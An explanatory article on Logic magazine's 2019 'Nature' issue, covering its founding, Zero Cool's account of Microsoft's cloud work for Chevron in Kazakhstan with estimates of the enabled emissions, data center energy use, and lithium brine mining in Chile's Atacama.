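# Logic Magazine's "Nature" Issue (2019): Climate, Computing and the Environmental Costs of Technology

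## What was the "Nature" issue, and who made it?

"Nature" is the ninth issue of *Logic*, a small, left-wing American print magazine about technology. Its articles are dated 7 December 2019 online. Its contributors wrote about oil companies that rent computing power from Microsoft and its rivals, mining for clean energy, and using machines to repair damaged ecosystems. These subjects all concern the physical side of the technology industry and the people who gain or lose by it.

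### The magazine

Five people founded *Logic* in San Francisco in 2017. Jim Fingal, Christa Hartsock, Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel were its editors, and Xiaowei Wang was its art director, according to The Stanford Daily's *Be shameless* (2021), a report on a talk the editors gave at Stanford University. Three of the editors came from technology jobs. Tarnoff had moved to the Bay Area to work as an engineer, Fingal had joined a friend's music-recommendation company, and Hartsock held a fellowship for software developers at the nonprofit Code for America. Weigel, who is married to Tarnoff, was finishing a doctorate in literature and film at Yale.

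Their manifesto declared, "Most tech writing is shallow and pointless." Harvard Magazine's *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions* (2017), a profile of the four editors, quoted the passage at some length. The editors wrote that reporters with too much work, too little pay and a deadline that evening could hardly be blamed for using the charming anecdotes about founders that company publicists gave them. Weigel later placed the magazine's readers "between the sycophants and the scolding."

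The editors paid for the first issue, "Intelligence," out of their savings and printed 500 copies. Harvard Magazine reported that more than 60 percent of the money went to writers, while the editors and their designer kept full-time jobs elsewhere. Weigel said they had studied how small magazines survive and were surprised to conclude that only a printed product could fund one. Five years later, Abdurahman and Wang (2022) wrote in *Logic(s)* that subscriptions had been the magazine's only source of revenue. They said it had always paid its contributors, but most of the core team worked for nothing and burnout was a constant concern.

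These finances probably affected the kind of evidence in "Nature". The editors had day jobs and no grants, so they could hardly fund months of investigative reporting, and they looked for people who already knew a subject firsthand. They put out an open call for each issue and commissioned other pieces directly. Weigel told the Stanford audience that she had once sat in on the seminar of a Harvard law professor who was ignoring her emails, and had asked him in front of his students to write for her. Many contributors were specialists with little practice in writing for the public, and Abdurahman and Wang say the editing was very rigorous partly for that reason.

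Each issue had a theme, usually a single word. The issues before "Nature" were "Intelligence," "Sex," "Justice," "Scale," "Failure," "Play," "China" and "Bodies," all of which Logic(s) still lists in its online store.

In January 2023 the founders handed the magazine to Wang and J. Khadijah Abdurahman, director of the We Be Imagining project. The two relaunched it as *Logic(s)*, which they described as the first queer Black and Asian technology magazine, and promised more international coverage, poetry and art. *Logic(s) grows its team with over twenty-five new copy editors* (2024), a notice from Incite, an institute at Columbia University, dates the relaunch to 2022, the year Abdurahman and Wang announced it. *Logic(s)* now appears twice a year.

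The magazine returned to the subject of "Nature" at least once before the handover. The theme of its sixteenth issue, published in 2022, was "Clouds." In computing, the cloud is processing power and storage that customers rent over the internet from companies with large data centers. In *Issue 16*, the Logic store's description of the issue, the editors traced the word to a symbol that engineers were drawing in network diagrams as early as 1970. They wrote that it had since become the main metaphor for a "global archipelago of warehouses." They planned to cover clouds in the sky as well as those in diagrams, and the destructive shapes that both can take. Under its new editors, the magazine chose the theme "Land" for Issue 23, which Logic(s) had on sale by 2025.

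### The contents of the issue

According to Incite, an issue of the old *Logic* had about eleven articles. Four pieces in "Nature", written by very different kinds of authors, deal with climate, mining and ecological repair.

"Oil Is the New Data" is a first-person account by an engineer whom Microsoft sent to Kazakhstan to help a Chevron-led joint venture produce more oil. The engineer used the pseudonym Zero Cool, as Business Insider noted. The essay circulated before the rest of the issue, and Fabiani (2019) summarized it on 27 November in *Microsoft employee reveals worrying information about the company’s partnership with Chevron*. The political scientist Thea Riofrancos contributed an essay on the mining that a shift to clean energy requires.

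The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni wrote about Biosphere 2, an experiment in the early 1990s in which eight people lived for two years in a sealed structure in the Arizona desert, among artificial versions of the Earth's ecosystems. The art platform e-flux, which published an extract while the issue was current, summarized her subject as the experiment's lessons for rescuing ecosystems on a warming planet.

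The fourth piece, Logic's *A Giant Bumptious Litter* (2019), is a long interview with Donna Haraway, a feminist philosopher of science who trained as a biologist and is best known for her 1985 essay "A Cyborg Manifesto." It ranges from her Catholic childhood in Denver to climate activism and the Green New Deal. The byline of a Portuguese translation, *Uma enorme e pretensiosa ninhada* (Weigel and Haraway, 2022), shows that Weigel conducted the interview. *The Guardian* ran an excerpt, so it too reached people who had never seen the magazine.

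The founders deliberately mixed different kinds of authors because they wanted technology workers, organizers and scholars to read one another. As a result, the four pieces call for different kinds of checking. Zero Cool, an engineer writing under a false name, is a witness, so the reader has to ask what one employee could see. Riofrancos and Battistoni are academics making arguments for a general audience. Haraway, an eminent philosopher, is talking at home, and several of her remarks about energy are asides.

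Observers have disagreed about how far the magazine had a political line. Harvard Magazine described it as less outwardly political than *Jacobin*, the American socialist magazine, and The Stanford Daily wrote that its editors were more interested in asking questions than in advancing a worldview. But Abdurahman and Wang, who was one of the founders, wrote that they shared the founders' commitment to "an anti-capitalist framework." The Haraway interview supports their account, since Weigel asks about rival socialist views of technology and the revival of socialist feminism, and expects her readers to care about the answers.

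This outlook puts the issue close to political ecology, the study of how power, ownership and labor determine who uses nature and who bears the damage. Geographers and anthropologists developed the field in the 1970s and 1980s, often by reexamining problems that officials had treated as purely technical. The classic example is soil erosion, which an agronomist might explain by steep slopes, heavy rain and bad farming. The geographer Piers Blaikie also asked why poor farmers were working such slopes, and found much of the answer in land ownership, taxes and crop prices. On his account, better terraces alone will not stop the erosion if farmers have nowhere else to plant.

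Weigel's introduction to the interview applies the same thinking to a phone. An influencer in Berlin posts pictures from a phone that workers in China assembled with cobalt from Congo. Women in the Philippines moderate the platform she posts on, and executives in Silicon Valley collect the profit. A conventional environmental assessment would add up the phone's energy and materials, while a political ecologist would also ask who owns the mine, who does the digging, and why the profit goes to California.

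### The setting in late 2019

Three public events of 2019 form the background to the issue. In February, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Edward Markey introduced a resolution in Congress for a Green New Deal, a ten-year program to move the United States to clean power while guaranteeing jobs. The resolution was nonbinding, and in March the Senate declined to take it up. No senator voted in favor, and most Democrats voted "present" to protest the way Republicans had forced the vote. The resolution still gave the American left its own climate program to debate, and part of that debate was about mining the metals needed for new batteries and turbines.

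In September, students and their supporters held a week of climate strikes around the world. Organizers counted more than seven million participants, and employees of Amazon and other technology companies walked out with them.

The day before the first of those strikes, Amazon pledged to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, which means cutting its emissions and offsetting whatever remains. Google announced a large purchase of wind and solar power on the same day. It had matched its yearly electricity use with renewable energy since 2017. Microsoft had for years charged its departments a fee for their carbon emissions. In January 2020, a few weeks after "Nature" came out, Microsoft promised to become carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon from the air than it emits.

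### Direct footprint and enabled emissions

To judge such pledges, a reader needs to keep apart two ways in which computing affects the climate.

The direct footprint of computing is the energy, water, materials and emissions needed to build and run the equipment. A video call has a footprint because data center servers use electricity to carry it and more electricity to stay cool. In the interview, Haraway says that if critics want to attack scholars like her, they should attack the jet fuel burned on the way to conferences. She adds that meeting by Skype doesn't avoid the problem, since the cloud has a carbon footprint too.

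Enabled emissions come from a customer's activity that computing services help to expand. When an oil company rents computing power to analyze its wells and extracts more oil as a result, the emissions from the additional oil count as enabled emissions. *Data and the new oil* (Munn, 2021) describes both effects in the oil industry. As the easy deposits run out, oil companies are turning to machine learning in the cloud to find new deposits and raise production. The computing itself depends on vast infrastructure.

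Some invented figures give a sense of scale. A data center that draws ten megawatts around the clock uses 87,600 megawatt-hours a year. If its grid emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, running it causes about 35,000 tonnes of emissions a year. If rented software raises the output of an oil field that produces 100,000 barrels a day by 1 percent, the field produces an extra 1,000 barrels a day. Burning a barrel releases roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the extra oil adds about 157,000 tonnes a year. The oil company might need only a small part of the data center to run the software.

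The second sum is much less certain than the first. A data center's electricity use can be metered, but nobody can measure how much oil a field would have produced without the software. Other producers may also pump a little less when the extra barrels reach the market, which would make the net increase in emissions smaller than 157,000 tonnes. The same kind of software can also reduce emissions, as when a customer uses it to find and close methane leaks.

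Companies account for the two quantities differently. Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sorts emissions into three "scopes." Scope 1 covers emissions from what a company burns itself, Scope 2 those from the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 those from the rest of its value chain, including the manufacture of its equipment. The direct footprint of a data center therefore falls under all three, so "direct" has a wider meaning here than in accounting, where it refers only to Scope 1. The oil company that sold the additional oil counts the resulting carbon dioxide, if it reports Scope 3 emissions at all. The cloud provider normally does not count it, so it could meet a net-zero target while its services helped customers sell more oil every year.

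Critics of Microsoft have made this point repeatedly since 2019. The climate outlet Drilled acknowledges that the company is taking many steps to clean up its own operations, but points out that it has also spent years selling cloud services and specialized machine-learning tools to fossil fuel companies. A Microsoft spokesperson told Drilled that technology has an important part in helping the energy industry decarbonize, and that this means balancing the world's present energy needs against developing future methods. The co-founder of a Microsoft employee group wrote in Fortune (2024) that they were proud of helping to strengthen the company's environmental pledges, but that its core business contributes directly to the climate crisis.

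## What does the issue say about cloud computing, oil and energy use?

In "Oil Is the New Data," the issue's main piece on computing and the climate, Zero Cool argues that technology companies compete to look green while they help oil companies pump more oil. The evidence is mostly an account of one business trip. Razzouk retold the story at length in December 2019 in *Episode 28* of the podcast *The Angry Clean Energy Guy*, and several other writers quoted from the article.

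### A week in Atyrau

The Tengiz field in western Kazakhstan holds roughly 26 billion barrels of oil. Chevron owns half of Tengizchevroil, the company that operates it, according to Wildcats and Black Sheep's *How Chevron Aims to Tap More Oil Below Kazakhstan's Grassy Plains*, a repost of a New York Times report. WinBuzzer (2019) names the other partners as ExxonMobil, the Kazakh state company KazMunayGas, and LukArko, a subsidiary of Russia's Lukoil.

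In 2017 Chevron signed a seven-year deal that made Microsoft its primary cloud provider. Microsoft later sent Zero Cool, an engineer, to Atyrau for a week-long workshop with the Tengiz venture. Zero Cool's subject was computer vision, software that interprets images. *What's the carbon footprint of that oil and gas AI contract?*, a notebook of calculations by Chris Adams on Nextjournal, quotes the essay's description of the attendees as a team responsible for raising output from 600,000 barrels a day to one million. Most of the Chevron managers were American, all but one were white men, and no one in the room was Kazakhstani.

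The managers also wanted to know where the site's workers were and what they were doing, "if they are doing anything at all." The 30,000 to 40,000 workers were nearly all low-paid Kazakhstanis who worked twelve-hour days for two weeks at a stretch. According to Razzouk, the managers proposed running software on footage from their existing security cameras. They would also use data from GPS trackers to spot suspicious driving and to see how often people went to the bathroom.

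One manager said the purpose was safety. Zero Cool later described the meeting as surreal, because everyone had calmly discussed building a "workplace panopticon," as Fabiani quotes it. (The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate.)

Oil at Tengiz comes up with large amounts of hydrogen sulfide, which can kill within minutes, so a company handling it has good reason to know where everyone is. Tengizchevroil (2024) describes its use of AI as part of a constant focus on employee safety. But safety doesn't justify counting bathroom breaks. Drilled reports that Microsoft and its partners in the fossil fuel industry have developed tools that monitor workers to save money. The same tracker can be used for both purposes, so a worker would want to know who sees the data and whether a supervisor can use it to dock pay.

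Zero Cool could see who was in the room and hear what they asked for. The production target and the size of the workforce presumably came from the client. The published accounts of the essay describe a discussion of surveillance but do not show that Microsoft built the system. No one could have learned in a week of meetings how much extra oil the software would yield.

### How data can raise output

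Zero Cool clearly explains why an oil company would want the cloud, and the explanation is mostly uncontroversial. Chevron has thousands of wells covered in sensors, which together generate more than a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of data a day. A single seismic survey can produce a thousand times as much. In a survey, a crew sends sound waves into the ground and records how long they take to bounce back from different layers of rock. Computers turn the echoes into a three-dimensional map, and geophysicists may then spend months marking its features before they recommend where to drill.

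Software can do part of the marking. Engineers train it on images that experts have already labeled, as they would to find tumors in medical scans, and it then picks out likely boundaries in new images. The work needs a huge number of processors for a short time and few afterward, so renting makes more sense than buying because the company pays for the machines only while it uses them.

Sensor data can also help at fields where the oil company has already found the oil. If a pump's vibration changes in a way that has preceded earlier failures, engineers can replace a part before the pump stops. A hypothetical plant that handles 600,000 barrels a day and avoids three days of unplanned shutdown in a year would gain 1.8 million barrels, or about 4,900 a day on average, without any new wells.

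Zero Cool is less convincing on how much the oil business is worth to technology companies. The essay presents oil as a prize in the "cloud wars" between Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In Fabiani's summary, the winner has to go where most of the money is, and six of the world's ten largest companies by revenue are oil companies. But an oil company's revenue is a poor guide to how much it spends on computing. Greenpeace's *Oil in the Cloud* (2020) cites a BloombergNEF estimate that oil companies would spend $2.5 billion on cloud computing and advanced analytics in 2020, rising to $15.7 billion by 2030. By comparison, Amazon's cloud division alone was expected to bring in more than $36 billion in 2019, according to an extract from the essay in beSpacific's *Oil is the New Data*. Oil was a valuable and growing market for the cloud companies, but they hardly depended on it.

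### What other sources confirm

The companies have confirmed the general picture themselves. Ingleton's *Chevron partners with Microsoft to meet digital transformation goals* reported that Chevron had chosen Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as its main platform. In Microsoft's account of the deal, Braun, a Chevron executive, looked forward to machine learning that would read seismic surveys faster and more consistently than people. The same article reports that Chevron's new facilities in Kazakhstan could generate more data than all its North American refineries. In The Nation's 2025 podcast episode *The Dirty Alliance Between Tech and the Oil Industry*, JS Tan describes seeing firsthand how Microsoft used its services to help Chevron extract more oil and gas.

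Greenpeace looked beyond Chevron and described 14 relationships between the three big cloud companies and the oil and gas industry. Microsoft appeared to have the most contracts, covering everything from exploration to refining. Amazon's were mainly for pipelines, shipping and storage. Google worked with the oil services company Schlumberger, which sold the resulting software to other producers.

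Greenpeace is a campaigning organization and wanted the contracts to end, but its report relied heavily on the companies' own announcements, which readers can check. On Kazakhstan, however, the report cites Zero Cool, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened at the workshop. That pseudonymous engineer is still the only source for the camera and bathroom-break proposals.

### How much carbon?

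Zero Cool's charge concerns enabled emissions. The Tengiz case shows how much an estimate of them depends on one assumption.

Chevron has said that the main expansion at Tengiz, which started up in January 2025, adds 260,000 barrels of crude a day. That is well below the increase of 400,000 that Zero Cool heard about, probably because the target of a million a day counts natural gas as well as oil. Nextjournal takes from the US Environmental Protection Agency a figure of 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each barrel burned. The sum is then:

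260,000 barrels × 365 days × 0.43 tonnes ≈ 41 million tonnes a year.

Software clearly does not account for all of this, so the table also gives the results if its share is 10 percent or 1 percent. The last column is based on the assumption that each extra barrel raises world consumption by only half a barrel, because other producers cut back.

| Share of the increase credited to software | Extra barrels a day | CO2 a year if all is burned | CO2 a year if half displaces other oil |
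|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 260,000 | 41 million tonnes | 20 million tonnes |
| 10% | 26,000 | 4.1 million tonnes | 2.0 million tonnes |
| 1% | 2,600 | 0.41 million tonnes | 0.20 million tonnes |

For comparison, Microsoft reported emissions of about 12.2 million tonnes for 2019. With no displacement, the software's share of this one project would equal a third of that at 10 percent, and about 3 percent of it at 1 percent. The 41 million tonnes is a little high, since some of every barrel becomes plastic or asphalt instead of being burned. Adams assumes that 81 percent is burned, but says the true share may be higher because he left out shipping fuel. For an increase of 400,000 barrels, he gets 51 million tonnes, roughly what Amazon reported for its whole business in 2019. He calls any division of that total between Microsoft and Chevron a judgment call.

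There are good reasons to choose a small share for Tengiz. The partners approved the expansion in 2016, the year before Chevron signed its deal with Microsoft. They eventually spent nearly $50 billion on it, and would very likely have extracted the oil without Azure. Software could still have helped them finish sooner, or keep the plant running for more days each year. ChemXplore's *Tengizchevroil (TCO) Digital Transformation Drives Safer, Sustainable Production* describes one tool that forecast when parts of the project would be complete, and another that gathers live instrument readings from across a plant to improve its output.

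Tengizchevroil's *Digital Transformation at TCO Becomes a Driver of Sustainable and Safe Production* (2026) notes that the venture has used advanced technologies throughout its history, so its older tools weren't trivial. Only the improvement over those tools can be credited to the cloud, and nobody can observe the same plant running on them for comparison.

The figure for ExxonMobil's contract is firmer because it comes from Microsoft, which said in a press release that its technology could support growth of "as much as 50,000 oil-equivalent barrels per day" by 2025 in the Permian Basin, a shale region in Texas and New Mexico. Exxon planned to go from 190,000 barrels a day to 600,000, so Microsoft was in effect claiming up to 12 percent of the increase. Companies tend to overstate their contributions in press releases, and "as much as" makes the figure a maximum. Software can also probably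 contribute more in shale than at Tengiz, since Exxon planned to drill thousands of separate wells and had to choose a place for each.

Greenpeace used that figure to estimate emissions of up to 3.4 million tonnes a year, equal to 21 percent of Microsoft's projected footprint for 2020. Before calculating the emissions, it excluded the gas from the 50,000 barrels and halved the remainder to allow for displaced production. The estimate is the best of its kind from the period, and it supports Zero Cool's argument more than anything that happened in Atyrau.

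### The companies' replies

Google conceded the most. In 2020 Will Grannis, a managing director at Google Cloud, said in an interview that the company would not "develop custom AI/ML solutions to facilitate upstream extraction." "Upstream" is the industry's term for finding and extracting oil. The promise covered only custom work, so an oil company could presumably still rent Google's ordinary servers to run its own software. Greenpeace welcomed the change but asked Google to wind down its existing contracts.

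Microsoft explicitly declined to cancel its oil contracts as part of its plan to become carbon negative. Amazon's policy was that its cloud services would help energy companies speed up their renewable energy business, but Greenpeace found only one example of this. Greenpeace also noticed that all three companies had rewritten their websites to address the "energy" sector instead of oil and gas. In April 2020, Amazon began redirecting visitors from its oil and gas page to its energy page.

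The companies generally defend themselves by saying that the world still needs oil while it builds better sources of energy. Microsoft has described its energy customers as balancing new forms of energy, carbon emissions and "the growing demand for fossil fuels." Clay Neff, Chevron's president of international exploration and production, was blunter about Tengiz, saying, "We know that the global demand for oil is going to continue to grow," as quoted in EHN's *Chevron boosts oil output at Kazakhstan's Tengiz field despite global energy shifts*.

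This rests on the objection that somebody would produce the oil anyway, which people use to mean two things. One is that Tengiz would have grown without Microsoft, which is largely right, and the low percentages in the table reflect this. The other is that other fields would pump more if Tengiz pumped less.

This second claim is only partly true, because extra supply also lowers the price and customers then buy more. EHN says the Tengiz expansion could push prices down. The literature that Greenpeace reviewed suggests that an additional barrel raises world consumption by about half a barrel, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.8. The objection therefore reduces the estimate by between a fifth and four fifths, but some increase remains.

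This argument is stronger against a single cloud company acting alone. If Microsoft had turned Chevron away, Amazon or Google could have taken the contract, and Chevron would have produced oil at about the same rate. A refusal would have to spread across the industry to have much effect.

### What Zero Cool asks of technology workers

That may be why the essay ends by turning to the people who write the software. Zero Cool admits helping to speed up the climate crisis and asks how technology can help the climate instead of hurting it. In Fabiani's account of the ending, change should come from the top but is slowly coming from below, as workers in both industries demand it. The podcaster Razzouk went further than the essay and urged campaigners to press cloud companies to stop hosting oil companies altogether, following the model of the movement to sell fossil fuel shares.

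Technology workers had been organizing for most of 2019. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice joined the September walkout with three demands: zero emissions by 2030, no custom contracts to help fossil fuel companies extract oil and gas, and no money for politicians who deny climate change. More than a thousand Google employees signed a similar letter in November. At Microsoft, the coalition Microsoft Workers 4 Good repeatedly called for an end to the oil contracts.

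Employees found it much easier to win promises about their employer's own emissions than to make it give up a customer. Greenpeace credits employee pressure, along with public outcry, for Amazon's pledge to reach net zero by 2040. But when Jeff Bezos announced the pledge, he also said that Amazon would keep working with energy companies, which he believed needed the best tools available for their transition. The limit Google set in 2020 is the closest to an exception, and it followed the departure of the head of its oil and gas business for Microsoft. Some of the organizers later continued their work from outside the companies. Will Alpine and Holly Alpine, both former Microsoft employees, founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign in 2024 and have worked with Adams on his research.

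### The electricity that data centers use

The issue covers the direct footprint of computing much less. Zero Cool mentions the companies' support for renewable energy mainly to contrast it with their oil contracts. Haraway notes in passing, correctly, that Skype calls have a carbon footprint, but she gives no figure.

Two months later, in February 2020, Eric Masanet and colleagues published a good estimate in *Science* of how much electricity the world's data centers use. They put the 2018 total at about 205 terawatt-hours, around 1 percent of global electricity use. This was only 6 percent more than in 2010, although the amount of computing had grown more than sixfold, because servers had become far more efficient and companies had moved their work out of wasteful server rooms into large, well-run data centers. At the average emissions of the world's grids, 205 terawatt-hours meant roughly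 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Tengiz expansion would add 41 million tonnes, though only a small part of that can be attributed to software. In 2019 it was reasonable for a writer on computing and climate to worry more about cloud customers such as oil companies than about the energy the servers used.

Data centers' electricity use has since climbed steeply. The International Energy Agency estimates that they used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, as Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November 2026 the agency projected 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, somewhat more than the roughly 945 in the main projection it made in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's report on the new projection, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data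 Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

Masanet's figure and the agency's come from different models, so dividing 485 by 205 does not give an exact growth rate. But in 2025 the agency estimated that data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, after growth of about 12 percent a year since 2017. That growth rate implies about 210 terawatt-hours in 2018, close to Masanet's result, so most of the rise is real. The 2030 figure is a projection that depends on how many of the planned data centers get built. None of the totals includes the energy needed to manufacture the servers or to run users' phones and home computers.

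### Chevron sells power to Microsoft

In June 2026 Chevron and Microsoft announced a deal that makes Chevron the supplier and Microsoft the customer, the reverse of their roles in Zero Cool's story. Under the 20-year agreement, Chevron will supply Microsoft data centers in Reeves County, West Texas, with 2.67 gigawatts of power from natural gas. Deliveries will begin in 2028 and increase through 2031. Blum (2026), in *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil*, reports that the plant, Project Kilby, will use Chevron's land and gas and at least seven large turbines. It will power the data centers directly rather than through the Texas grid, and the partners could later add solar power and batteries.

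Jeff Gustavson, who runs Chevron's new energies business, told Blum that cloud companies once wanted to talk only about renewable power, which is not one of Chevron's strengths. About two years ago they began asking about gas, because they needed more electricity than they could be sure of getting from the grid. Noelle Walsh, who heads Microsoft's cloud operations, said that growth in AI and cloud services requires energy infrastructure "that can scale quickly and reliably." Blum writes that Microsoft has relaxed its climate goals but not abandoned them. Gustavson raised the possibility of capturing the plant's carbon dioxide and argued that AI should help fight climate change over time.

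At full output, 2.67 gigawatts of capacity would generate about 23 terawatt-hours a year. A gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so without carbon capture the total would be a little over 9 million tonnes a year. That is an upper estimate, since some of the turbines will probably serve as backup, but it is more than twice the 10 percent estimate for software at Tengiz. These emissions can also be attributed to Microsoft without guesswork, because it is buying the electricity. Chevron hopes to sign more such deals, and its chief executive, Mike Wirth, has said he is willing to raise gas production in the Permian to supply them.

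## What does it say about mining and supply chains?

The essay on mining, "What Green Costs" by Thea Riofrancos of Providence College, is about lithium, the light metal in electric car batteries, and the salt flat in Chile's Atacama Desert that supplies much of it. *The ‘Alterlives’ of Green Extractivism* (2023), by Blair, Balcázar and colleagues, gives a web address for the essay in the "nature" section of Logic's site. The paper cites it, alongside other works, for several claims, including that more mining has become a condition of sustainable development, that lithium mining has thrived under free-market policies with considerable harm to local communities, water and wetlands, and that scientists disagree about how the salt water pumped by lithium companies interacts with fresh groundwater nearby. Riofrancos made her fullest case for using less lithium later, in a 2023 study of American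 transport and in her book *Extraction* (2025).

### From brine to battery

Australian companies mine lithium from hard rock, while in Chile and Argentina it is dissolved in brine beneath salt flats. The Atacama flat covers nearly 1,200 square miles and holds an estimated 8.3 million tons of lithium, according to Grist. Two companies, SQM of Chile and Albemarle of the United States, extract lithium there.

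Lithium miners drill through the salt crust, pump up the brine and run it through a series of shallow ponds. As the sun evaporates the water, different salts crystallize in turn, leaving a liquid rich in lithium. Workers treat it with chemicals and send it to a plant, which turns it into lithium carbonate, a white powder that battery makers buy. Blair and colleagues write that evaporation can take 18 to 24 months and that 95 percent of the water in the brine goes into the air.

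Danwatch, a Danish investigative newsroom, reported that the two companies together pumped nearly 2,000 liters of brine a second, or more than 63 billion liters a year. Sierra Club's *Clean Power at a Steep Price* reports more than 100,000 gallons per ton of lithium. If that means a ton of lithium carbonate, the about 35 kilograms needed for a mid-sized electric car's battery would take roughly 15,000 liters of brine.

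### The dispute over water

SQM says this brine is no loss to anyone. It is about ten times saltier than the sea, so nobody could drink it or water a field with it, and the company says its monitoring shows no harm to the lagoons around the flat. Consistent with this view, Chilean law classes brine as a mineral, so regulators track how much river water, fresh groundwater and seawater a mine uses, but not how much brine.

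The company's critics worry that pumping brine from the middle of the flat could lower the water at its edge. Rain and snow from the Andes sink into the ground and flow downhill toward the flat. At the edge, the fresh water meets the denser brine, rises over it and surfaces as lagoons and wetlands, where flamingos feed. If pumping lowers the brine, the boundary between the two could shift. The effect depends on the layers of salt and clay between the middle and the edge, and it might take decades to appear.

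Studies of lithium mining's environmental effects have reached different conclusions. In 2019 Wenjuan Liu and colleagues used satellite images to show that vegetation and soil moisture had declined over two decades while the mines expanded. This correlation doesn't establish that mining caused the decline, because the region was also getting drier. A 2022 study by Brendan Moran and colleagues found no correlation between brine pumping and changes in the area's surface water, and attributed less than 10 percent of freshwater use to the lithium companies. BMW and the chemical company BASF, which both have an interest in lithium, funded that work. Another 2022 study, which Blair and colleagues cite, linked lithium mining and shrinking surface water to a decline in two of the three local flamingo species.

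The companies are certainly removing brine faster than nature replaces it, at least where they pump hardest. Researchers at the University of Chile reported in 2024 that the ground there was sinking by one to two centimeters a year. Damage to the wetlands is plausible, but nobody has reliably measured how much of it comes from brine pumping. The companies also run many of the monitoring wells, so outsiders depend partly on their data. Van Pampus, Hogenboom and colleagues (2023) studied how this knowledge is produced.

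The shortage of fresh water is much better documented, though lithium mining is only part of the cause. Blair and colleagues report that local communities hold rights to about 92 liters a second, while mining companies in the area, including the operators of two large copper mines, hold rights to 2,739. Chile's water authority banned new extraction from part of the aquifer in 2018, and in 2022 the government sued Albemarle and both copper mine operators for overusing it.

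Regulators accused SQM of pumping more brine than its permit allowed, and in 2019 they approved the company's $25 million compliance plan. The Council of Atacameño Peoples, which represents 18 Indigenous communities, then won a court case that halted the plan, and later demanded that the state revoke SQM's permits. In 2020 SQM promised to halve its brine extraction by 2030.

### What the communities get

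Blair and colleagues did their research for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and for an observatory that campaigns to protect the salt flats. Blair wants a moratorium on brine evaporation, according to NRDC's *Lithium Mining Is Leaving Chile's Indigenous Communities High and Dry (Literally)*. But the researchers heard mixed views of mining in their 41 interviews and 13 workshops and public events. Some residents felt they were benefiting from lithium, and Albemarle has an agreement to share revenue with the Council of Atacameño Peoples.

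Even the benefits of mining can cause quarrels over water. SQM supports a winemaking cooperative in the oasis village of Toconao. Rudecindo Espíndola, a farmer and activist there, told the researchers that winemakers filled their storage tanks from the same canals that watered family gardens. To avoid another argument in the farmers' WhatsApp group, he and others would check the canal every half hour until the water came back.

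Critics call this kind of economy extractivism, meaning one built on removing raw materials from a place largely for the benefit of people elsewhere. In *The political ecologies of "green" extractivism(s)* (2024), Dunlap, Verweijen and Tornel use a more exact test from the Uruguayan scholar Eduardo Gudynas, whose four criteria are a high volume of material, intense extraction relative to the surroundings, export, and concentrated ownership. The Atacama meets all four if brine counts toward the volume. "Green" extractivism adds an environmental justification, so a company can present a new mine as climate policy.

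The word "extractivism" has since spread well beyond mining. In a 2020 essay for Global South Studies, Riofrancos noted that scholars were writing of "data extractivism" and "financial extractivism," and that nearly anything can be extracted in this sense. That breadth makes the term less useful because it obscures the difference between copying a person's browsing history, which leaves the original intact, and evaporating brine, which removes water that the company does not return.

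### Decarbonization as a political choice

Riofrancos wants the world to stop burning fossil fuels. In 2019 she co-wrote *A Planet to Win*, a book in favor of a Green New Deal, with a group that included Alyssa Battistoni, who wrote the Biosphere 2 essay in the same issue of Logic (Khalili, *Extractive Frontiers*, interview, 2025). Dunlap and colleagues are far more hostile to such programs. They argue that talk of low-carbon technology is "pointless until capitalist growth imperatives are stopped."

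She therefore faces a harder problem than they do. In *Extraction*, she asks, "If climate action requires more extraction, do the ends justify the means?", a passage read back to her in an interview for The Creative Process. She felt that she had no way out of this dilemma. Elsewhere in the book, she argues that the places where mining expands are "not simply given by nature, but made by political decisions," along with investment, unequal power and often violence. If so, politics can also help determine how much mining is needed.

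The 2023 study *Achieving Zero Emissions with More Mobility and Less Mining* quantified this. Riofrancos wrote it with Alissa Kendall, an engineer at the University of California, Davis, and several others for the Climate and Community Project, a left-leaning research group. They modeled four ways for the United States to eliminate emissions from passenger transport by 2050. In one, Americans keep driving as much as before, but in electric cars. In the other three, they make progressively more trips by public transit, by bicycle and on foot, in denser towns. The researchers also varied the size of car batteries and how much lithium recyclers recover.

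Driving less cut projected lithium demand in 2050 by 18 to 66 percent. Smaller batteries alone cut it by up to 42 percent, even if Americans depended on cars as much as ever. Combining every measure cut it by up to 92 percent, but that figure compares the best case with the worst, in which cars remain dominant and their batteries grow. The reduction would be smaller compared with a middle scenario.

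The model shows that very different amounts of lithium are compatible with zero emissions, which is what Riofrancos needed to establish, but not that Americans would vote for the lower amounts. Denser suburbs and new rail lines take decades to build, and a car bought in the meantime may stay on the road for 15 years. Limits on battery size look more practical because a government could introduce them through taxes or rules on vehicle weight. Drivers who make long trips would object, though.

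One of the study's most quoted projections is also out of date. According to that projection, American electric cars alone could need three times as much lithium by 2050 as the world was producing when the study was done. World production was about 100,000 tonnes in 2021 and about 240,000 in 2024, so the same demand would now be less than one and a half times the world's output. The mining industry can evidently expand fast, which makes a physical shortage less likely but gives people in places like the Atacama more reason to worry about mining.

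### Fossil fuels need more extraction

Defenders of electric cars reply that fossil fuels are much worse. The world extracts more than 15 billion tonnes of coal, oil and gas every year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2021 that clean energy used about 7 million tonnes of minerals in 2020, and that this would rise to about 43 million by 2040 if governments met the goals of the Paris climate agreement. Current fossil fuel extraction outweighs even the 2040 figure by about 350 to one.

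Critics of electric cars often cite the estimate that an electric car needs 6 to 10 times the minerals of a combustion car, which Global Voices' *The green transition's barren footprint* (2025) takes from a United Nations report. The comparison leaves out fuel. The IEA counted about 200 kilograms of minerals in a typical electric car, excluding steel and aluminum. An American car that gets 25 miles to the gallon and is driven 12,000 miles a year for 15 years burns about 20 tonnes of gasoline.

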